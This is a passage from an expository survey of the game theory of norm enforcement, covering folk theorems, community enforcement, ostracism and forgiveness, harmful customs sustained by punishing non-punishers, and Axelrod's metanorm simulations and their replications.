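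Fudenberg and Maskin show that this sequence can fail once players discount the future even slightly. In their example, a punisher loses 2 a round while holding the offender's payoff to zero. A player will accept that loss only under the threat of a longer punishment. Whoever imposes the longer punishment loses even more, so the threat that makes them impose it must be longer again. Because players give little weight to rounds in the distant future, eventually no threatened punishment is long enough to make someone carry out the one before it.

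Two players can avoid the escalation by both punishing each other for a fixed number of rounds after any offence. If either departs from the punishment, it restarts. For any payoffs above the reservation values, these strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is above some threshold below 1.

With three or more players, the punishers also need a reward. When one player offends, the others hold that player to the reservation value for a set number of rounds. Play then moves to a permanent arrangement in which each punisher gets slightly more per round than they would have got as the offender. A punisher who shirks becomes the new offender and permanently loses this bonus. Sufficiently patient players will punish because the losses from punishing are temporary and the bonus is permanent.

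The bonus is possible only if the group can reward punishers without rewarding the offender equally. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require the set of attainable payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs, so those who punish suffer exactly as much as the offender. As a result, no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are, even though each player's reservation value is zero. Abreu, Dutta and Smith later weakened the requirement in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (1994). Under the weaker condition, as summarised in Manea's *Repeated Games* (2016), no two players may have equivalent payoff functions. The fence game meets this condition because each member bears the burden of their own work.

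### One punishment for every offence

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that in a game with n players, any outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without deliberate randomness) can also arise from a plan with only n + 1 paths. One path describes normal play, and each of the others describes the punishment of one particular player. Players therefore do not need the separate response to every possible history of offences that the folk theorem seems to call for.

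For the band of 30, that means 31 paths. If Ben rests, play switches to Ben's punishment. If Cal then does not do his part in punishing Ben, play switches to Cal's punishment, the same one he would have received for resting. If Cal resists, his punishment starts again. The punishment need not depend on the offence, so members only need to know who departed from the plan most recently and how far the current punishment has run. Standing simplifies the moralists' rule in a similar way.

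Abreu's theorem applies to games in which players act simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give two examples in which it fails because players move one after another within a round. Some outcomes in such games require a punishment tailored to the offence. When people first work and then punish, the round also has stages, so Abreu's theorem may not hold. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's result is unaffected because they check each phase of their game directly.

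### How much players have to know

All these results assume that everyone sees everything that everyone has done. On that assumption, large groups are no harder to govern than small ones. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the patience required need not rise with the number of players. If the band simply stops work for ever after any defection, a member gains 0.9 once and loses 2 in every later round. Working is the better choice if

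0.9 ≤ 2w/(1 − w),

where w, the chance of another round, takes the place of δ. This holds when w is at least 0.31. For a group of 300 with the same b and c, the figure is 0.33. It was mistakes that made this rule hopeless in large groups, and the calculation leaves them out.

When players see only noisy signals of what others do, group size matters again. Wolitzky describes a result he obtained with Takuo Sugaya for a group whose members learn K bits of information per round. If (1 − δ)N/K is very large, where N is the number of players, people behave almost as if there were no future. A large group that observes only its total output therefore needs extremely patient members, whereas one that tracks individuals has more information.

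### Enforcement among strangers

In many communities, people deal with a different partner each time and see little of what happens elsewhere. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the folk theorem to this setting by giving each person a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates by a fixed rule. A person needs to know only the label of the partner they meet. With these labels, patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome.

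The label has to allow for forgiveness. yyasuda (2005), in a summary of the paper, explains that when a community already contains many guilty people, it is hard to ensure that innocent members still have reason to follow the rule. Kandori avoids this problem by letting the guilty regain a clean label. The result then holds for any population size and any way of matching partners.

Kandori's other result does not require labels. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. Players do not recognise each other and see only what happens in their own matches. Everyone cooperates until they experience a defection, and then defects against every later partner. A single defection therefore spreads through the population until it reaches the original defector's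 future partners.

The fear of starting this spread deters a patient player from defecting first. It is harder to see why a victim would pass the defection on. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that someone who meets a defector in the first round will think that hardly anyone else is affected yet. The victim can slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate, and so will punish the next partner only if doing so is worthwhile in itself. Kandori's theorem shows that, for any g and any population size, the strategy works if both l and δ exceed certain thresholds. A large l makes it too risky to keep cooperating when the next partner might defect. But the threshold for l becomes implausibly high as the population grows, and a single mistake destroys cooperation for good.

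In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison removed the condition on l by making the punishment milder. A random public signal occasionally ends the punishment, and everyone cooperates again. Ellison sets the chance of this signal so that a player who has seen no defection is just willing to cooperate. Once defection has begun to spread, one more defector makes less difference, so a victim has less reason to refrain from punishing. Players who are patient enough can then sustain cooperation for any g and l, and cooperation survives small independent mistakes.

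Ellison's result relies on a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma, which is that defecting always leaves a player better off in the short run. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) study games where punishing can immediately leave the punisher worse off. For example, a buyer whom one seller has cheated has little reason to refuse the next seller, who is probably honest. They show that cooperation is still possible if the community is large enough and its members are patient enough, though the strategies are much more complicated.

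Cooperation among anonymous strangers is also very sensitive to people who never cooperate. Wolitzky reports that if each person has even a small fixed chance of being one of them, average payoffs in a large population fall almost to what they would be if everyone defected, however patient the others are. Recognising partners doesn't help much if (1 − δ)N is large, because any given pair then rarely meets again soon enough to matter.

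If partners can tell each other about everyone else's standing, cooperation is possible in much larger groups. It then depends on (1 − δ) log N being small, and going from a thousand people to a million only doubles log N. This works only if people are willing to report what they know.

### Why a victim might keep quiet

In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) show that the harshest punishment can give victims a reason to hide an offence. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs, and each pair meets at random times at an average rate λ. Only the two partners know when they met and what happened. Before working, they can show each other evidence of past dealings. They can withhold this evidence but not invent it.

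Partners choose how much effort to make. Someone who makes effort a lowers their own payoff by a² and raises their partner's by a + a², so each gains a if both make that effort. Someone who shirks while the partner works gets a + a², which is a² more. If the only penalty is that this partner never cooperates again, that extra a² must not exceed the value of their future dealings, λa/r, where r is the rate at which people discount the future. The highest effort they can sustain is therefore λ/r, which is 2 when λ = 2 and r = 1.

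Now suppose Ann loses both partners for ever if she cheats either of them. Each pair could sustain an effort of 4 if the third person automatically received evidence of every offence. If Carol can learn that Ann cheated Bob only from Bob, Ann might meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her too, which lowers the sustainable effort to about 2.6.

But if Ann cheats Bob and he then meets Carol, who knows nothing about it, he will not tell her. If he did, he and Carol would shun Ann for ever and go back to an effort of 2 between themselves, because each would have only one partner left to lose. That would be worth 6 to Bob, counting the future. If he keeps quiet, Carol makes an effort of 2.6, and he can cheat her for a payoff of about 9.2. He prefers to tell the truth only if the normal level of effort is no higher than 2, the level that two people can sustain without gossip.

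Ali and Miller prove that this limit applies to any number of players. Permanent ostracism never gives anyone a higher expected payoff than separate enforcement within each pair. This holds even if the community also treats concealment as an offence, because Bob hides what Ann did so that he can cheat Carol, and he already loses her cooperation for good by cheating her.

Forgiveness restores Bob's reason to be honest. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can look forward to working with her again, and he would delay that by becoming an offender himself. In a community of n people, temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism if r < 2λ(n − 3). With four people, the condition is r < 2λ, and it becomes easier to meet as the community grows. In Ali and Miller's construction, each offender returns at a separate random time. If all offenders returned together, it would bring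 no improvement, because Bob could cheat Carol and still be back in time to work with Ann.

The problem arises only when meetings are private. If everyone knew that Ann and Bob had met, Bob's failure to show evidence of an honest exchange would reveal the offence, and permanent ostracism would work.

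## Why the rule can hold harmful customs in place

Boyd and Richerson's "anything else" includes behaviour that harms everyone in the group. The conditions for a stable group of moralists left out b/n, the share of an act's effect that comes back to the person who performs it. When the behaviour is harmful, that share is a loss, which gives members an extra reason to refuse, but it is usually too small to matter in a large group.

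Suppose the rule requires every member to keep a smoky fire burning all day, with the figures used for the moralists (n = 30, c = 5, p = 1, e = 0.02). The smoke makes everyone ill, so b is negative. If b is −15, every member loses 0.5 to each fire. With 30 fires burning, each member loses 15 a round to the smoke and 5 to tending a fire. Someone who lets their own fire go out saves 5.5 but loses 28.4 to punishment, so the fires stay lit. On these figures, a member is better off refusing only when b falls below about −700, and by then every member is losing more than 700 a round to the custom.

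### Six people and a bad custom

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds, in which payoffs in both rounds count equally. In each round, every player chooses between a customary action and a desirable one. Between the rounds, players can vote to expel each other.

| In one round | Payoff from the customary action | Payoff from the desirable action |
|---|---|---|
| All six follow the custom | 25 | – |
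| Some follow it and some do not | 0 | 40 |
| Nobody follows it | – | 100 |

An expelled member gets −150 in the second round.

Without expulsion, the custom would not last. A player earns 40 from the desirable action instead of 25 from the custom if the other five follow the custom, and 100 instead of 0 if none of them do. Everyone therefore chooses the desirable action in both rounds and earns 200.

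Now suppose the players expect each other to follow the custom in the first round and to expel anyone who doesn't. In the second round nothing comes afterwards, so everyone still in the group chooses the desirable action and gets 100, however many members remain. Expelling someone therefore costs the others nothing, and they are willing to do it. In the first round, each player compares two totals:

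- obeying: 25 + 100 = 125
- refusing: 40 − 150 = −110

All six obey and finish with 125, 75 less than they would have had without ostracism. The penalty is far harsher than it needs to be. A lone refuser gains only 15 in the first round, because the payoff of 100 requires everybody to change. The custom would therefore survive as long as an expelled member got less than 85 in the second round.

Players would have to punish leniency in a longer game, though not in this short one. When a group of n players follows the custom, each earns 5(n − 1) per round, so losing one of six members lowers that from 25 to 20. The others would therefore rather forgive an offender, and only the threat of being punished for leniency under the Banishment rule stops them. Over ten rounds, with the custom in force for the first nine, each player would collect 325 instead of 1,000.

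The customs Hirshleifer and Rasmusen have in mind include paying a customary wage when a different wage would balance supply and demand, refusing to lend at interest, refusing to hire Black workers, and fighting duels over insults. The same games also have an equilibrium in which nobody expels anyone and everyone does the desirable thing. Many theorists would expect players to reach this equilibrium because it is simpler and better. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen reply that historical accident can leave a society in the worse equilibrium.

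### When dealing with an outcast makes an outcast

*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) had already described an economy with this kind of trap. In Akerlof's model, a caste code sets which jobs members of each caste may hold and how everyone must treat anyone who breaks it. An employer who hires someone from the wrong caste for a job becomes an outcast, and so does anyone who keeps dealing with that employer.

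A baker might be able to make better bread by hiring a talented cook from a forbidden caste. But even customers who care only about the bread will shop elsewhere, because anyone who keeps buying from the baker risks losing their own job and suppliers. The baker then loses more than the cook's talent could bring in. Competition normally rewards employers who ignore irrelevant traits, but here it punishes them. This can happen even if nobody is prejudiced, as long as everyone expects the others to follow the caste code. To escape the code, people have to defy it together, in a group large enough for its members to live by trading with one another.

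Honour codes can spread disgrace in a similar way. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, mention vendettas in which a man who fails to take revenge becomes known as a coward, and so do people who befriend him. They also mention student honour systems that hold students guilty if they fail to report a cheat, or fail to report a classmate who didn't report one.

In Akerlof's equilibrium, the threat of being cast out keeps everyone from breaking the code, so nobody is ever cast out. Many Indians do stay in their family's line of work. *Those Who Can't Sort, Steal*, a study of caste and occupations in rural India, cites a 2004–05 sample in which only 41 per cent had a different occupation from the head of their household. But other explanations of caste don't require an order to shun anyone. *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation* (Choy 2015) proposes a model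 in which people who deal with another group can sustain less cooperation within their own, which gives them enough reason to avoid outsiders. In that model, better enforcement of contracts can make the divisions disappear. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey 2026) applies the economics of identity, in which people follow a group's norms largely to preserve their idea of who they are. So the survival of a harmful custom is not enough to show that fear of punishment sustains it.

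### The country of electric shocks

The best-known illustration of the trap is an imaginary country in Alexander's (2014) *Meditations on Moloch*, which builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark about a society that lasts even though all its citizens hate it. The country has two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one, everyone else must unite to kill that person. As with the moralistic strategy, the duty to punish extends to those who fail to punish, so a citizen who spares an offender must also be killed. If everyone expects the rules to be enforced, everyone has reason to obey them, even without a dictator.

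The ban on speaking out, which is not part of the moralists' rule, keeps citizens from learning that the others hate the shocks too and from agreeing on a day to stop.

*The Axiological Treadmill* argues that such a country would not stay miserable. Citizens who skip the shocks die, so over many generations the survivors would come to want the shocks, much as people want to eat. The counter-argument is that selection would stop once people could just about bear the required shocks, because further tolerance would bring no advantage, and they would go on suffering.

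### A hundred prisoners and their dials

Jessica Taylor's *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) works out a similar case with numbers. A hundred prisoners who cannot die each control a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Every prisoner wants it as low as possible, so all would be best off with every dial at 30. Instead, they follow a rule that normally requires each of them to set the dial to 99. If anyone went below the required setting in the last round, the rule requires 100 for one round.

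A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees in this round but raises it by one degree in the next. A prisoner who refuses to join in the punishment, choosing 30 when the rule requires 100, lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees in that round, but everyone then spends the following round at 100 instead of 99. Prisoners who value the next round at more than 0.7 times the present one will therefore obey at every point, so the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

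Many commenters on *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* ask why a prisoner would punish someone who had just made things better for everybody. The only reason is that the other prisoners will punish anyone who doesn't. That threat is enough to sustain the rule, but it doesn't explain how the rule began.

Other comments point to real weaknesses. One weakness, which the moralists share, is that if nobody ever makes a mistake, prisoners who never punish do as well as the rest and could become common. In both cases, occasional mistakes remove the problem.

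A second weakness is that the equilibrium is stable only against people who act alone. Two prisoners who keep their dials at 30 lower the temperature to 98.6, which is better than 99, even if the other 98 punish them in every round. One commenter notes that everyone choosing 30 is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can gain by changing strategy together, but everyone choosing 99 is not.

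However, more prisoners must act together to escape a milder rule. If the rule required 98 degrees, it would take three. If it required 80, it would take 29, because each of them lowers the temperature by only 0.7 degrees while the others hold their dials at 100. A moderately harmful custom may therefore be safer from revolt than an extremely harmful one.

One character in Taylor's dialogue uses the example to argue against punishment in general. The character argues that punishment makes the worst possible outcome worse, which makes more bad equilibria possible, and that players in a prisoner's dilemma can already cooperate without it. This is right for two players. But in a band of 30 whose members make mistakes, withholding cooperation soon fails, as the fence showed, and punishment makes some good outcomes possible as well as bad ones.

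### What a rule cannot demand

Even in theory, the rule cannot hold every behaviour in place. The most obvious limit is that other people have to notice violations. In the band where the target behaviour leaves a member 5 worse off and punishment leaves them 28.4 worse off, a member does better by refusing if the others detect fewer than about 18 per cent of refusals. Rules about private conduct are often hard to enforce for this reason. Centola and colleagues cite a classic study of a religious community whose members publicly endorsed bans on gambling, smoking and drinking but broke them in private, and a later study that found much the same with food rules in vegetarian student houses. Rules about belief are even harder to enforce, because a group can respond only to what people say and do.

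The total penalty must also be worse for a person than the behaviour, so the threat of death can't make people accept certain death, though it may make them accept a risk of it. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, discuss the mass suicide of November 1978 in Guyana, where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died. Jones had held repeated drills in which members drank without knowing whether the cup contained poison. Willer and colleagues suggest that after enough of these drills, protesting may have seemed worse than drinking. When one woman, Christine Miller, argued against the plan, a chorus of others criticised her, though nobody can now establish how many of them believed what they were saying.

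Jonestown shows another limit, since the custom destroyed the group that enforced it. A rule can persist only if the group that follows it survives. A rule against having children, for example, lasts only as long as new members keep joining.

A harmful custom also lasts only if members prefer obeying to leaving. In the camp with the smoky fires, each person loses about 20 a round, so anyone who could live alone with a payoff of zero would leave. The rule may fail in Alexander's country for a similar reason, because some citizens might rather die than face eight hours of shocks every day. A group can demand more of its members if it can make life outside the group worse, as the caste code does by cutting outcasts off from work and trade.

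Finally, people have to agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose Ada visits a neighbouring band, and 15 of the 30 members think the rule forbids it. They punish her. In the next round they must also punish the 14 others who did not. Each of the 15 loses another 14 × 0.5 = 7 by doing so, which is more than they lose by following the target behaviour. The 14 believe they have done nothing wrong and learn only that half the band is against them. A rule about something easy to see, such as a wage or a style of dress, is much less likely to split a group this way than one that takes judgement to apply.

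### Enforcing a rule one dislikes

None of these limits requires anybody to like the rule. Under recursive punishment, people who dislike it enforce it because they fear being punished for leniency. The sociologist Macy points out that game theory can show that such enforcement is credible but can't explain how a population comes to adopt it. Centola and colleagues propose that people also enforce rules to look sincere. Committed supporters of a rule may suspect that others obey only to win approval, and someone who also criticises rule-breakers looks like a true believer. Centola and colleagues call this false enforcement when the person privately opposes the rule.

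They tested the idea in a simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Fewer than one per cent were true believers, who always obeyed the rule and also enforced it if too many neighbours broke it. The rest opposed the rule with a conviction S between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent was the share of its neighbours enforcing the rule minus the share enforcing the opposite. An opponent obeyed if the pressure exceeded S, and also enforced the rule if the pressure exceeded S + 0.125, where 0.125 represents the burden of enforcing. At the start, all agents acted on their own beliefs and none enforced anything.

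If three believers are side by side, each sees at least six of its eight neighbours disobeying and starts to enforce. An opponent who borders on all three faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375, which is enough to make nearly any opponent obey. About two thirds of opponents, those with S below 0.25, would also begin enforcing. That raises the pressure on their own neighbours, and enforcement spreads. Eventually the original believers see nobody breaking the rule and stop enforcing it, while the opponents continue to enforce it on one another.

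Five believers were enough to make the rule spread almost every time if they were clustered together, but not if they were scattered at random. Adding an equal number of opponents who never changed their minds didn't stop the spread. Once everyone enforces the rule, it is stable even with no believers.

When Centola and colleagues let false enforcers in their model come to believe in the rule, widespread compliance collapsed. Believers enforce the rule only when they see disobedience, so converts stop enforcing it once everyone complies, whereas insecure opponents keep enforcing it.

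Nobody in this model punishes others merely for failing to punish, so it shows a different way to reach the same outcome. It also relies on an assumption about behaviour that Willer and colleagues later tested.

In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but C had vinegar added. Before giving their own ratings, each student saw four sets of ratings that supposedly came from other students but were generated by the computer. All four praised A and rated B even lower than the vinegary C. After the student had answered, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with them by giving A and B the same rating. Each student then graded the others' skill as tasters. Half the students believed that these grades would be public, and half that they would be anonymous.

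One student's data were lost. Twenty-seven of the remaining 51 rated B below the identical A. When their grades were public, these conformists rated the tasters who had agreed with the majority above the lone dissenter. When their grades were anonymous, they favoured the dissenter. Students who hadn't conformed favoured the dissenter in both cases. False enforcement predicts this pattern, which appeared even though nobody had told the students to punish dissent.

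The study is small, and some of the 27 may not have been conforming. Eleven students rated B above A, against the majority, so ratings of the identical wines evidently varied somewhat at random, in both directions. Willer and colleagues also could not assign students to conform or dissent, only to grade publicly or anonymously. A second experiment, in which students evaluated an academic text, gave similar results. In a third, observers thought that people who enforced a norm genuinely supported it.

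Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that if enforcing a norm makes people look sincere, groups will enforce their norms for as long as they have insecure members with something to prove. But this signal depends on enforcement being voluntary. Willer and colleagues note that where people are obliged to enforce, as in an honour system, enforcing may look no more sincere than obeying. A fully recursive rule creates that obligation, so it would weaken the motive to enforce in order to look sincere, while adding a stronger motive, to avoid being punished.

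Recursive punishment can keep a custom in place even after everyone learns that the others dislike it. All 30 members of the band could know that everyone hates the fires and still keep them burning, as long as each expects the other 29 to punish. A custom that people follow only because they wrongly think others believe in it, however, can collapse once they learn what the others think. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. White Americans in the late 1960s, for instance, greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation.

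### Whether to tolerate the tolerant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, responds to this danger by advising people to "tolerate tolerance". He accepts that cooperation needs some punishment of defectors. But looking down on someone for refusing to condemn a third person punishes a non-punisher, which can lock a group into a harmful equilibrium. His example is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who speaks kindly of almost everyone, including people Yudkowsky considers hopeless. If Yudkowsky thought less of Goertzel for that, he would be insisting that Goertzel share all his dislikes before the two could work together. Yudkowsky suggests judging people only by their own mistakes.

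Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought this went too far. One agreed with the advice but wanted a companion piece on the many situations where letting non-punishers off means tolerating free riders, with bad results. Another said that people who actively shield an offender may deserve blame, but that those who merely do nothing rarely do. A third welcomed Goertzel's generosity in private life but not in his role as chair of a conference, where turning down bad work was part of the job and his leniency had let in some talks that wasted everyone's time.

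## Axelrod's metanorm simulations and their replications

In 1986, six years before Boyd and Richerson's paper, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test whether punishing non-punishers could keep a norm alive. He was already known for work on cooperation between two players, but Axelrod (2006), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, a short look back at the 1986 paper of the same name, explains that two-person games cover only part of how societies cooperate. He used the term "metanorm" for a norm that one must punish those who let a violation pass. In his runs, adding a metanorm was enough to establish the norm every time. Later researchers found that this result depends on how long the simulation runs and on details that Axelrod had little reason to think important.

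### The norms game

Twenty players repeatedly get a chance to break a norm, for instance by cheating in an exam. Each player has two traits. Boldness (B) governs how readily the player defects, and vengefulness (V) is the probability that the player punishes a defection it has noticed. Both take one of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1), which the program stores as three binary digits and sets at random at the start. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe one generation of the game as follows:

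1. Each player gets four chances to defect. For each chance, the program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other player will notice a defection.
2. The player defects if S is lower than B. Defecting earns the player 3 and takes 1 from each of the other 19.
3. Each of the others notices the defection with probability S, and anyone who notices it punishes with probability V. Each punishment takes 9 from the defector and 2 from the punisher.
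4. Players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves in the next generation. Those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program keeps the population at 20.
5. Each binary digit in a copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, which introduces new levels of the traits.

Axelrod ran this five times for 100 generations. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) report in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* that two of these runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with low levels of both, and one with high vengefulness and low boldness.

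Axelrod interpreted these different endings as stages of a single process. Boldness falls first because defectors lose more from punishment than they gain. Both traits start at an average of one half, so a player who defects when S is 0.5 can expect 19 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 punishments, losing about 43 points to gain 3. Vengefulness falls next because punishing brings the punisher no direct benefit. A fully vengeful player can expect to punish about 14 times in the first generation, losing 27 points in total, while a player who never punishes avoids this loss and is just as well protected.

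Once few players punish, boldness returns. A bold mutant gains 3 points from each defection while everyone else loses 1, so after four defections it is 16 points ahead, and its descendants take over. When everyone defects at every chance, each player ends the generation with 4 × (3 − 19) = −64 points, compared with 0 if everyone had kept the norm. A single vengeful mutant can't reverse the collapse, because it would punish about 38 times and lose 76 points, while each of the others would lose only 18 from being punished.

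Five short runs with three different endings are weak evidence for this account, but a much larger replication supports it. Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

### Punishing those who let a defection pass

The metanorms game adds punishment for leniency. If a player notices a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the other 18 players has the same probability S of noticing this leniency. Anyone who notices it punishes with probability V, which lowers the lenient player's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. Nobody is punished for failing to punish leniency.

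All five of Axelrod's runs now ended with high vengefulness and low boldness. A player who spares a defector saves 2 points but can expect to lose 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV points, which is about 40 when S and V are both one half. Sparing a defector is the better choice only when S × V is less than about 0.012.

Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. If almost everyone starts with a vengefulness near zero, players who spare defectors are unlikely to be punished for it, so there is no pressure for vengefulness to rise. A random start gives an average vengefulness of one half, well above the level where this happens.

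### One trait for two kinds of anger

Axelrod's two-step chain of punishment doesn't fail, even though nobody enforces the last step, which should make it fail. This is because a single trait decides both how often a player punishes defectors and how often it punishes those who tolerate them. A player that stops punishing leniency therefore also becomes lenient towards defectors, and the others punish it for that.

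If willingness to punish cheats and willingness to punish leniency could vary separately, the norm could break down, starting with the punishment of leniency. Players who punish every cheat they notice but never punish leniency avoid losing 2 points each time someone else lets a cheat off, so they become common. Players can then let cheats off without being punished, and once most do so, cheating becomes profitable again. Axelrod saw this danger and wrote that "the trick, of course, is to link the two kinds of vengefulness".

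Axelrod defended the link on psychological grounds. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, quote his suggestion that the defections that make people angriest are probably also the ones they are angry to see tolerated. Two of Axelrod's examples show what this might look like. In one, the crowd at a lynching turns on a bystander who will not go along with it. In the other, the authorities in communist states accused someone, called on others to denounce the accused, and treated anyone who held back as an offender too.

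Both examples show people punishing non-punishers in support of something harmful. They are weaker evidence for the link, because a story about a crowd can't establish that the people most eager to punish offenders are also the most eager to punish bystanders. In the communist case, fear of the authorities could also explain why people joined in, whatever they felt about the accused or those who kept silent.

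### A million generations

A hundred generations were too few to show whether the norm would last. When Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times with Axelrod's settings, the norm was in place in almost every run after 100 generations but had usually collapsed by a million. Mahmoud and colleagues put the share of collapsed runs at nearly 70 per cent. By then the starting conditions no longer mattered. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the long-run share of time the game spends in each state does not depend on where it starts.

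Galan and Izquierdo attribute the collapse to the norm's success in reducing boldness. When everyone is fully vengeful, a defector gains 3 while the others lose 1 each, a relative gain of 4. If S is the chance of being seen, punishment takes an expected 171S from the defector and 2S from each of the others, a relative loss of 169S. Defecting is therefore advantageous only when S is below 4/169, or about 0.024, so a little boldness remains. The few remaining defections are hard to see, and so is any failure to punish them. At S = 0.01, sparing a defector avoids a loss of 2 from punishing and brings an expected loss of at most 1.62 from being punished in turn. Forgiving players then do better, so vengefulness falls and defecting becomes more tempting.

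Boyd and Richerson's moralists avoid this problem because everyone sees every violation, however rare, whereas players in Axelrod's game violate the norm when they are least likely to be seen.

Vengefulness can also fall by chance. If boldness drops to zero, nobody defects, and all players score the same regardless of their vengefulness. Vengefulness can then drift down until a bold mutant appears and finds hardly anyone willing to punish.

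The result also depends on severe penalties. In one round, a player can gain at most 3 from defecting, but could lose up to 171 through punishment for defecting and up to 3,078 through punishment for leniency. Galan and Izquierdo thought people would realistically react less strongly to leniency than to the offence. People at a meeting, for example, may grumble at a latecomer but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain. They therefore divided both the penalty for leniency and the loss from punishing it by ten, to 0.9 and 0.2. With these values, a player does better by sparing a defector whenever S × V is below about 0.12, ten times the earlier threshold, and the norm soon collapses and does not recover.

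When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm instead survived in almost all runs over 200,000 generations. With more temptation, players also defect when others are more likely to notice, so players who fail to punish are easier to catch and vengefulness stays high. A norm may therefore last longer if people break it often than if they rarely do, at least as long as the two kinds of vengefulness stay linked.

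### A tie that changes the outcome

Even the figure of 70 per cent depends on a detail that Axelrod left open. When nobody defects, every player scores zero and the standard deviation is zero. Taken literally, the reproduction rule then gives every player two copies, because each score equals the average plus one standard deviation. Galan and Izquierdo followed this rule and removed half of the 40 copies at random. Mahmoud and colleagues instead let each player leave one copy, since all had done equally well. With that change, the norm collapsed in only 13 per cent of runs (128 of 1,000), each lasting a million generations.

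Doubling and halving the population makes vengefulness fluctuate. In one example, it lowered average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation in which nobody had defected. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a note that treating ties differently could significantly change the long-run results.

The mutation rate matters too, but not in a simple way. Mahmoud and colleagues obtained these results over a million generations:

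| Mutation rate per binary digit | Runs that ended in collapse |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (Axelrod's rate) | 13% of 1,000 |
| 0.005 | about 8 of 10 |
| 0.001 | 40% of 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | none of 1,000 |

They don't explain the pattern, and the figure for 0.005 comes from very few runs. With no mutation at all, the first generation determined the outcome. Some of those runs ended with high boldness as well as high vengefulness, because the most vengeful players at the start also happened to be the boldest.

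Whether the norm survives also depends on the method of reproduction. Galan and Izquierdo tried a tournament in which the program picks two players at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times. Under this method, the norm collapsed early and almost never recovered. The tournament leaves more to chance, so vengefulness drifts further while nobody is defecting.

It is debatable whether a collapse after hundreds of thousands of generations counts against Axelrod. If people revised their habits once a week, a million generations would take about 19,000 years, and few human norms need to last that long. Galan and Izquierdo reply that a generation in the model has no fixed length in real time. The runs with milder penalties damage Axelrod's conclusion more, because the norm fails early in them.

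### Separating the two kinds of vengefulness

Prietula and Conway tested the link between punishing defection and punishing leniency by giving each player a third trait, metavengeance, which alone decided how often it punished leniency. They ran the game 100 times for 1,000 generations, and the norm survived, contrary to what Axelrod's argument implied. Boldness, vengefulness and the number of defections did not differ significantly from those in the linked version. Metavengeance settled about 40 per cent below vengefulness. They concluded that the link is unnecessary and that separate traits enforce the norm more efficiently.

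But 1,000 generations may be too few to show the unravelling. When defections are rare, players seldom have occasion to punish leniency, so those who never punish it gain little advantage and selection against metavengeance is weak. Metavengeance was 40 per cent lower than vengefulness, which cannot exceed 1, so it was at most 0.6. That is close to the 0.5 that random starting values and mutation alone would produce, so selection may not have had time to reduce it. Galan and Izquierdo did not run this version, but they thought a norm without the link was unlikely to last.

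An earlier simulation supports their suspicion. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, separated the two traits in a modified game with a much larger population, usually 2,000 players. When every player could observe all the others, metavengeance fell to zero in all runs.

Yet the norm could survive even then. In Sobkowicz's version, only the first player to notice a defection punishes it, and one player can punish everybody. An occasional mutant who punishes leniency is therefore enough to keep the rest vigilant, provided the penalty for leniency exceeds the burden of keeping watch. Defection stays rare if the penalty for it exceeds the gain. This works without the link only because a lone enforcer has so much power, and in most real groups one person could not effectively discipline 2,000 others.

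Separate traits can also let one group dominate another. Prietula and Conway divided 30 players into a strong group of 20 and a weak group of 10. Defecting harmed only the other group, whose members could punish the defector. Players who failed to punish could be punished by their own group. A weak player's punishment took 3 from a strong defector instead of 9. With linked vengefulness, boldness stayed above the middle of the scale in both groups. With separate traits, it fell to 1.61 out of 7 in the weak group and did not change in the strong one, so the strong players had in effect established a norm against defection by the weak group.

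### Who sees what, and how players learn

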